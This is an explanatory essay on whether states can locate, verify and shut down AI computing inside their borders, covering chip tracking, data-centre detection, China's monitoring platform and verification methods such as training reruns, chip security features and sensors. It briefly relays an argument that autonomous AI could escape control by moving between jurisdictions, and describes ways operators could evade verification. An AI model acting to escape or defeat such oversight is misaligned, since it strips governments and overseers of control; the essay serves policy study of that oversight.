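# Whether Governments Can Verify and Control AI Inside Their Borders

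## The question and the argument for state control

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on large numbers of specialised chips, which sit in data centres, draw electricity and exchange data over networks. All of this equipment is in some state's territory, and states have long experience of licensing buildings, running power grids and supervising telephone companies. Researchers in AI governance therefore ask how much power over AI a government gets from its power over the equipment, and in particular whether it could find and stop an AI system or project within its borders.

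Governments may want to verify and control AI inside their borders for several reasons. A model may help its users build weapons, or a company may train one illegally. The most serious case is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI system that acts on its own. The question has already arisen in practice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how an American export-control order in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from all users.

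Verification means establishing, with evidence that others can trust, what AI computing exists and what its owners use it for. Control is the ability to prevent, limit or end the development or use of an AI system. A government can have either without the other. It could cut power to an industrial district without knowing which building held the chips, and it could not then prove to a suspicious neighbouring country that nothing was running elsewhere. It could also know a data centre's address, owner and purpose but have no law that allows it to close the site.

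People in this debate often talk about a "kill switch", a technical means or legal power to shut down an AI system quickly. Perez, a professor of law, thinks the term is misleading because a switch determines only what an operator can interrupt. Someone must also have the authority to order the shutdown, evidence must justify it, and the law must establish whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. When control is divided among many actors, stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another.

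### Compute, training and weights

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculations. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* explains that the conversion compares a chip's highest rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and imprecise kind that suits AI, with the H100's. A chip half as fast counts as half a unit. The measure is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the job.

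Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Chinese official statistics use the PFLOPS, which is 10^15 operations per second and close to the rated speed of one H100. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, 10,000 H100s could perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, and in practice a good deal fewer, because chips sit idle while data arrives. Regulators use the amount of computation as a rough stand-in for how dangerous a model could be, and set compute thresholds above which a rule applies. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

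Training builds a model, and inference runs it. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the same model takes a cluster of only a few.

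A government can stop a model's development by finding one very large cluster, but to stop its deployment it has to find every copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that inference takes most of the world's AI compute, so a popular chatbot is quite visible. An inspector is more likely to miss a single copy running on perhaps a few dozen chips. That copy may still be enough to do harm, since a model needs to design a pathogen only once, however few people use it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment cannot by themselves protect against the worst risks, and that governments must also watch development.

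### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Developers make a model from data, algorithms and compute, and they need talented people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues rated each of these inputs, and the finished model, on four properties that affect how easily a government can control them. The ratings are judgements, and compute rated best on all four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
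|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size and power use. By the paper's estimate, an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a building that uses that much power needs permits and a grid connection. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them. This isn't possible with an algorithm once its inventors have published it. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed,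 whereas nobody has a good measure of the talent in a laboratory. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

These properties do not all help the same government. Concentration of supply gives leverage to the states where the designers and factories are, and through them to the United States. A government that merely hosts chips benefits from this concentration only if it can see which chips enter the country. Detectability and excludability matter most for control inside a country's own borders.

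Computing power can be easier to govern than algorithms and still be hard to govern, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there, or whether its machines are used for AI at all. Some narrow systems, such as those for military use, may be dangerous even with very little computing power.

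### The argument in six premises

Different writers have made different parts of the argument for state control. Together, the parts supply six premises for the conclusion that a state can stop an AI project on its territory if it wants to.

| Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute. | Small clusters, distributed training and copied models |
| 2. Compute, power supplies and cables are physical things, and they lie in some state's territory. | Finding the computers inside a country; Small clusters, distributed training and copied models |
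| 3. The state can see them and tell what they are doing. | Finding the computers inside a country; Checking what known computers are used for |
| 4. The state can order their owners to stop, or cut them off. | Ordering a company to switch off a model; Cutting off electricity; Cutting off internet and telephone networks |
| 5. Companies and officials carry out the state's orders. | Illegal operators, smuggled chips and uncooperative local officials |
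| 6. What escapes is too small to matter. | Illegal operators, smuggled chips and uncooperative local officials; Small clusters, distributed training and copied models |
| If the conclusion holds: does control make AI safer, and can other states rely on it? | Whether state control lowers or raises the risk from AI; What governments can promise each other and verify |

The conclusion holds only if all six steps are true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. They are not really independent, since a state that can monitor AI well is probably also one that companies obey, but the calculation shows why the conclusion can be doubtful even when every step sounds reasonable.

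Barnett's plan for restraining AI relies on much the same chain. States would forbid training runs above a compute threshold, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Barnett thinks this is feasible at present because a fairly small number of large data centres hold the great majority of AI chips, measured by performance.

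The sixth premise concerns hidden capacity, meaning AI chips that the relevant authority does not know about or cannot locate. The absolute amount of hidden capacity matters, whatever its share of the total. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even a regulator that tracked 95 per cent of them would miss 100,000. That is the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, although the missing chips would have to be brought together or linked well enough to work as one.

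### Why China looks better placed

In a centralised state, the leadership directs regulators, grid companies, telecom carriers and local officials with few independent checks. The third, fourth and fifth premises look stronger there, and China is the usual example.

In computing, China and the United States differ first in who decides where data centres go. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how China's state planning agency steers demand for computing from the rich coast to the energy-rich west, through eight planned national hubs and ten data-centre clusters. In the United States, private capital and local permits determine where data centres are built. Regional transmission organisations and utility commissions divide control of the power grid under a federal regulator, and private firms build most of the broadband. The essay is about industrial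 competition and does not present the hubs as a means of stopping anything, but a planner who has sited and connected a data centre knows where it is.

Chinese planners want to go further and allocate computing like a public utility. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes the China Computing Net, a grid of computing centres that a provincial government laboratory is developing with Huawei. Whoever schedules jobs on such a grid could presumably refuse them. But MERICS doubts the coordination will work as intended. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres, and the head of the National Data Administration has since urged local governments not to build in a "blind and disorderly" way.

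The state controls electricity and telecommunications more directly. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run most of the electricity network. Three state-owned carriers dominate telecommunications, with some 1.7 billion mobile subscriptions between them at the end of 2023, according to the 2024 edition of *China*, a country report by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom. All internet providers must connect to the outside world through gateways that a ministry oversees, and the internet regulator answers to a Party commission under Xi Jinping. The 2025 edition gives China zero out of four for the independence of its regulators. Freedom House counts this as a failing, but it strengthens the argument for state control, because the leadership can direct the networks without going through an independent agency.

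It seems more certain that companies would obey the state in China than elsewhere. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when the authorities halted the stock-market listing of the payments firm Ant Group at the last minute, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi just after it had listed in New York. But Singer and Sheehan also show that the government's willingness to use this power varies. Chinese leaders relax control when they feel behind in technology, and in 2023 the internet regulator softened its draft rules on generative AI after scholars and companies objected.

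Some writers on the forum LessWrong argue directly that state control could make AI safer. *Is CCP Authoritarianism Good for Building Safe AI* says that American companies tend to be allowed to proceed until a ban arrives, while the Chinese state may close a company or jail its staff, though the post's author would not trust the Party's aims. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post by a co-author of a 2025 workshop paper on Chinese regulation, makes a narrower and better-supported case. Chinese regulators already make companies test their models against a list of 31 censorship risks before release, so they have the authority and staff to demand tests for dangerous capabilities as well. At the time of the post they had not done so, and none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy. The precedent also covers only firms that offer a public service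 and want to stay in business, so it is little evidence that a state could control an operator in hiding.

Market states have an advantage that this comparison tends to leave out. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the US government had the legal power and the will, it could reach most of the relevant chips through those companies' head offices, where it would find far better records than a Chinese inspector would be likely to find in a warehouse of smuggled servers.

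Others deny that even an authoritarian state could keep control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the boldest case, arguing that autonomous AI can evade one jurisdiction by moving to another, that interrogation cannot frighten it into complying, and that in the long run it will make authoritarian states less secure. Barnett's doubts are technical. Chips may spread until nobody can track them, and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 a year. Local officials may also shield a data centre that brings them growth. These objections depend on different conditions. A system that moves abroad still needs chips in some country, so it can escape control only if its weights get out and reach a host whose government cannot or will not act. Falling compute requirements would defeat the argument for state control even in a country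 with sealed borders and obedient officials.

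## Finding the computers inside a country

A government has to find AI chips before it can control them. It can search sales records, customs declarations, building permits and electricity accounts. It can also order owners to report what they have, study satellite pictures, or rely on informants. Most of the records exist for other reasons, such as collecting duty or limiting air pollution, and each source gives only part of the answer. For example, a chip company's accounts may show who bought 50,000 chips but not where they are, and a satellite picture may show a data centre but not who owns the machines inside.

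### Sales records, permits and informants

Few companies sell AI chips, so their financial accounts are the best place to start. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the world's stock from the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report, then divides it among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used these data to check how many chips could be traced to their owners. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. (These are apparently H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's total in that unit is also about 20 million.) It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

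Chips in the mixed group are not necessarily secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the figures lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, ordinary businesses and national laboratories among the likely owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for worldwide.

A company with headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another, so a government that knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Customs records help locate them. Epoch AI uses these records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chips made at home never pass through customs, so a country with its own chip industry also needs factory records.

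Investigators can detect missing chips by comparing two sets of records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites press reports of one case. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. National trade statistics can also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country.

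The larger of the two Malaysian figures comes from Chinese customs. If the difference consists of smuggled chips, as Epoch AI suspects, they were smuggled only from the American point of view, and Chinese officials recorded them on arrival. Selling such chips inside China is legal. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025 (with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), but for these reasons the estimate is little help in judging how many chips are hidden from the Chinese government.

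Permits can reveal a data centre's address. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that in the United States these generators normally require an air-quality permit. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the site's owner, address and blueprints. Operators usually buy enough backup power to cover peak demand, so generator capacity indicates the data centre's size, although the largest new sites increasingly have too little backup for this to work. Permits describe plans, which can change, and they are less likely to help when somebody installs servers in a building that already has the necessary power and cooling.

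Informants may know about chips that are missing from official documents. Smugglers' brokers are fairly easy to meet because they have to find customers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* identified more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China and spoke to 25 of them. Even so, Epoch AI assumes that journalists and prosecutors have detected only about a quarter of the diverted compute, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traced restricted chips through six months of government records and trade data, also thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

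### Reporting duties in the United States

It would be simpler to make owners report their chips. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, tried to do this. It required reports on the largest training runs, and it also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster to tell the government its location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. The order also called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, a procedure known as "know your customer".

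The government needed regulations to make these duties permanent. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have added advanced models and computing clusters to its existing surveys of industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized the rule. The Biden administration had also proposed a regulation on customer checks in January 2024, but it had still not been implemented more than two years later, when ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* urged the Commerce Department to do so.

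A new administration that wanted the information would face several legal obstacles. The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence but needs periodic renewal by Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), all but a few sections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 under the latest extension. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill to renew and revise the act, according to a later Congressional Research Service overview. A reporting duty based on the act can end if the president changes or Congress misses a renewal deadline, so a separate statute would be more secure.

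Privacy and trade secrets are the other main obstacles. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would collect the data, how the government would keep it safe, and whether disclosure would violate personal privacy or a company's proprietary interests. They expect the most resistance to monitoring devices inside chips, and cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the case, so the legal question was never settled. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that the government ask only for what it needs, such as whether a training run exceeds a threshold, and not for the training data.

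These objections are much weaker against a simple register of sites. A company whose building plans are already public in a permit file can hardly claim that the building's address is a trade secret. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the government could learn a lot by questioning only those five. A reporting duty works poorly against an owner who intends to break the law, but it shortens the search for undeclared sites because officials can set aside the declared ones.

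### China's monitoring platform

China has gone further than the United States and connected many of its data centres to a national monitoring platform. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that at the end of March 2026 the country had 1.88 million PFLOPS of "intelligent" computing capacity, the official term for computing meant for AI. About 72 per cent of this, or 1.37 million PFLOPS, was connected to the platform. More than 80 per cent of the national total was in the eight planned hubs.

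*China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026), an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, describes the system at the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. The system covers the ten main clusters in the hubs and some sites elsewhere, and displays live data on the location, load and use of computing capacity. This data is meant to help planners send each job to a suitable available machine, according to the job's urgency, its budget and the chips it needs. Wang and Wu do not mention a safety function or any check on what a job does. Still, an official who wanted to close a connected data centre would know that it existed and roughly how busy it was.

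The missing 0.51 million PFLOPS equals about half a million H100-equivalents, since one H100 performs about 0.99 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind used in the official figures. That many chips would fill about 50 sites of 10,000 each, or five frontier-scale clusters of 100,000.

But a data centre that is not connected to the platform is not necessarily hidden. Officials included the half million PFLOPS in the national total, so somebody must have counted it. The hidden capacity that matters for control would appear in neither official number. The hubs hold eighty per cent of the national 1.88 million PFLOPS, or 1.50 million, while the whole platform covers only 1.37 million, so at least 0.13 million PFLOPS must be in the hubs but off the platform. The gap probably exists because the work of connecting data centres is unfinished. China's data centres use chips of very different designs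 under many different operators, and a national committee is still refining the technical standards for linking them.

Outsiders could try to detect such capacity by comparing the official total with an independent count. The official total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS, according to a Chinese government speech that a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out. Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for Chinese buyers looks much lower, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also covers only five chip designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese. By ChinaTalk's count, the other Chinese makers had supplied around 200,000 H100-equivalents.

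The units differ too. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode, so these chips count for half as much as they do in the Chinese statistics.

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip in China and estimated 460,000 H100-equivalents imported legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made domestically, or about 1.8 million in total. (Its headline figure of 2.8 million also includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.) The official total falls between ChinaTalk's counts with and without smuggled chips. Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know whether the official statistics include smuggled chips, and estimates of smuggling are so uncertain that the official total could omit a very large number of chips or none. The comparison suggests that the official total is about the right size but does not establish that it is complete.

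### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, wanted to know at what size a data centre becomes too small to find. They reviewed the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, assessing how well the measures would work as the amount of compute needed for a violation fell. They expect that governments could still supervise known data centres and track new chips from the factory even at low thresholds. They expect the search for undeclared existing chips to fail first. Governments would need to do this search only once if every new chip were tracked.

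At the time of the analysis, Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's chips, though it could trace 78 per cent to an owner. By 3 December 2026, the share located had grown to 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI now covers 96 sites. A small team achieved this increase using mostly public information, so the original 15 per cent reflected the project's progress more than the limit of what can be found.

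Large data centres are easier to find because they have to get rid of a great deal of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of three sizes with similar buildings and electricity customers.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power demand | Cooling visible from outside | Others with a similar steady demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital campuses |
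| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large number of medium-sized businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but produces 10 MW of heat. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel roof. An installation of 100 fits into a 12-metre container and can be cooled by the kind of unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

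Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, which most offices and shops do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier study that estimates there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A utility can pick out loads of this size, though some belong to factories. The same study estimates there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and in the United States alone, millions of businesses could be confused with them.

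Other methods help less. Intercepting communications reveals little because the heaviest traffic in a training cluster runs between its own machines and never reaches an outside network. Vibration or noise sensors can confirm a suspicion about one building, even an underground one, but someone has to place them nearby first.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a searcher can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately conceals them, and that the chances drop sharply below that. The evidence for the exact figure is thin. It comes from a single project, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where the limit lies, and the sample included no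 data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number depends on one analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have capabilities unknown to outsiders.

There are also reasons to think the figure is too optimistic. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although it expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI's researchers usually begin with a news story or a company announcement. They found a group of Amazon sites in Mississippi by searching images of a single county, after reading that the company was building there. Someone without such a clue would have to examine every building and deal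 with many false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads in a country with a million commercial buildings.

All of this assumes that the operator is not trying to hide. An operator who is hiding can weaken most of the signals, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider the effect very uncertain. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Nobody can trace about a million chips worldwide, and that number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

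### What a state can see at home

The 10 MW figure mainly describes what someone can see from above, so it is a better guide to what a foreign observer can detect than to what the home government can. Foreign observers can use satellites without the country's permission, but they need access to its airspace to fly aircraft and drones, and cooperation from its utilities to get electricity records. A hostile government would refuse both. The home government can fly over sites and obtain electricity records, and it can also check customs files and unpublished permits and send inspectors.

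Foreign observers have been quite successful at finding and assessing the largest Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company statements that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers. But the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese computing as a lower bound, because they cover only some systems and information about the country's computing infrastructure is hard to obtain. The Chinese government presumably has the addresses of all the hub data centres.

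At home, a government can also combine methods that fail for different reasons. If satellite images missed 30 per cent of the sites of a certain size, and electricity records independently missed 30 per cent, using both would miss only 9 per cent. The two methods are not entirely independent, because small sites are harder to find with either. Electricity records also reveal only chips that are running, and many are idle. ChinaTalk assumed, in an estimate based on demand, that only 10 to 30 per cent of China's installed chips were working at any given moment. Import and sales records cover idle chips too, which is one reason to match them against electricity records.

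A home government's greatest advantage is that it can tolerate false alarms. Suppose a country had 20,000 electricity customers with a steady demand of about 1 MW. One hundred inspectors, each making two visits a day, could check them all in 100 working days, and they could skip every hospital and declared data centre. If the inspectors were honest and could recognise what they saw, a determined government could therefore probably find most sites of this size, about 1,000 H100-equivalents. That is well below the limit for satellite detection. For sites of 100 H100-equivalents, there might be two million customers to check, and the same inspectors would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years.

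Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial barriers, which affect how much of the advantage a government can use. In the United States, many utilities hold the electricity records and local authorities hold the permits, so a federal agency would have to gather them piece by piece, with a legal basis for each demand. In China, the leadership could order the two state-owned grid companies to hand over their customer data, but Wang and Wu do not describe such an order. The platform in Shenzhen monitors data centres that have joined it, and finding those that have not would be a separate project.

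## Checking what known computers are used for

A government that has found a data centre still needs evidence of what the chips inside are computing. The same 10,000 chips could be training a new model, running a chatbot or forecasting the weather. The owner will usually want to supply that evidence without handing over the model.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

Many proposals build on a scheme from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. Chips hold a model's weights in memory while training it. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its most basic software) saves snapshots of those weights at random moments and stores them for an inspector to retrieve later.

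The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the training data, the program, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints. The developer also computes a hash of these files, a short string of characters that changes if the files change. Giving the inspector the hash commits the developer to one account of the run without revealing the files' contents.

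The inspector then picks some chips at random and retrieves their snapshots, and the developer must show which declared run each snapshot came from. To test the record of a run, the inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the calculation with the recorded data and settings on a cluster that both sides trust, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match only has to be approximate, because two runs of the same program can round numbers slightly differently. Once the record passes, the inspector can use it to work out how much compute the run took, or whether the data included anything forbidden.

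Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and somebody uses 10,000 of them for an undeclared run. Each chip the inspector draws has a 1 per cent chance of being one of them, so a sample of 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, of including at least one. To catch a run on 1,000 chips with the same confidence, the inspector would need a sample of about 3,000.

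The reruns also take little computation, because inspectors need to repeat only a small random sample of the record. If a developer has falsified 5 per cent of a record, 60 randomly chosen segments will include a false one about 95 per cent of the time. In a record of 10,000 segments, those 60 amount to 0.6 per cent of the original computation. If the original run occupied 10,000 chips for 100 days, 60 similar chips could check it in another 100 days.

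A developer might still get past this check by constructing a false record. For example, it could choose data that makes the calculation lead to the required weights even though the real training went differently. Shavit left this problem open, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a review by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), still listed it as unsolved two years later. A developer might also scramble the weights in memory so that the snapshot is unrecognisable. The scheme covers only chips the inspector knows about, which is why Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory.

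### Security features inside the chips

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 20 verification methods and grouped the main ones into six layers, each of which could detect violations on its own if fully developed. A complete system has to establish that the owner's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no large undeclared work, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. Someone planning to cheat would choose whichever of these four the inspectors check least well, so checking the other three well adds little. The review covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

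One layer of verification uses security features built into chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software can log what the chip does and sign a certificate that, for example, certain code and data produced a certain model. With a related feature, Confidential Computing, two parties can read a program and then run it on data they keep secret from each other. An inspector could use this feature to test a model without being able to copy the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

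This layer gives the most direct view of the computation and could expose both false declarations and unreported jobs. But it relies on the suspect's own hardware, and chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and by the review's estimate, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The features are on sale today, but Baker and colleagues do not expect them to withstand a determined government.

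Engineers could go further and build chips that will not run a job without proof that it follows the rules. Such chips would enforce the rules as well as verify compliance, and they would work even in a data centre that nobody had found. They would also let whoever issues the permissions disable other people's computers, so some designs require several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Taps and sensors outside the chips

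Two more layers use separate devices that an inspector can attach to existing machines and engineers can design for security alone. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between machines, and software compares the sample with what the declared job should have produced. This can expose a false declaration or a large undeclared job, but it fails if the traffic is encrypted and the inspector has no key. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but the connections there are often proprietary and built into the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would need to redesign them. Taps between whole servers are easier to install but reveal less.

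In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were fairly hopeful about a related device, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

Inspectors can compare the jobs an owner declares with readings from analog sensors, which measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips supply 300,000 chip-days. If the power readings show that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared jobs add up to only 270,000 chip-days, the owner has to account for the other 30,000, the equivalent of 1,000 chips working all month. The readings reveal little about what the chips computed, so an inspector would combine them with reruns of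 the declared jobs.

A measurement error of 10 per cent could account for the missing 30,000 chip-days. An owner could also declare a deliberately inefficient program and use the time saved for something else, so the inspector needs a good estimate of how fast an honest program would run. Narrow error margins might require millions of sensors, one on every chip. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues regard both taps and sensors as unfinished technology that a capable opponent could probably get around for now.

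### Employees, inspectors and cameras

The three remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them, and they can help to detect any kind of violation, including attempts to tamper with the technical devices. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini named 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them reported it. If 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 per cent.

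A violator would therefore restrict the work to a small, loyal and closely watched group. This becomes easier as AI does more of the engineering, although people still have to build and maintain the data centres. Interviews can also fail because some people lie well. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research on better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's cooperation, but they can rarely show outsiders how they know something.

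Governments could start using these methods almost at once. American legislators have already proposed something similar for chip smuggling. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected and forbid employers to punish them. The bill still needs the approval of the House and the president, and it deals with illegal exports, so it would not reward or protect an engineer who reported an illegal training run.

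The review does not count inspectors and cameras as a layer because a violator can evade them too easily. Cameras can still show whether anyone has removed a chip or interfered with a sensor, and inspectors who visit during construction can look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on visits, arguing that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet, since inspectors could count chips and set up cameras straight away.

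An inspector can't learn what jobs chips are running by counting them, and needs some access to the code. A human expert can investigate a suspicious result but will remember any secrets they see in the process. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since someone could erase an AI system's memory afterwards. They don't say when such systems would be reliable enough.

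### What cloud companies can see

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which already keeps records on its customers for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these companies as intermediaries, just as they require banks to identify customers and airlines to check passengers. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims, and withdraw computing power from those who break the rules.

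A cloud company can tell from the invoice alone whether a job could exceed a compute threshold. For example, a customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days can perform at most about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above a threshold of 10^26. Heim and colleagues think that companies can probably also tell from basic technical data whether a large job is training or inference. Companies cannot tell what data the customer used, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities, unless they can look at the code.

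Google and Meta run their own data centres, so the developer and the supplier of computing power are the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but a company's report on itself is less reliable than a supplier's report on a customer. A customer could also rent computing power abroad. Or it could split a job among several suppliers or hire through shell companies, which a regulator would notice only by combining the suppliers' records.

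The United States has imposed customer checks on data centres abroad. Under a rule the Commerce Department announced in November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its arithmetic), or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

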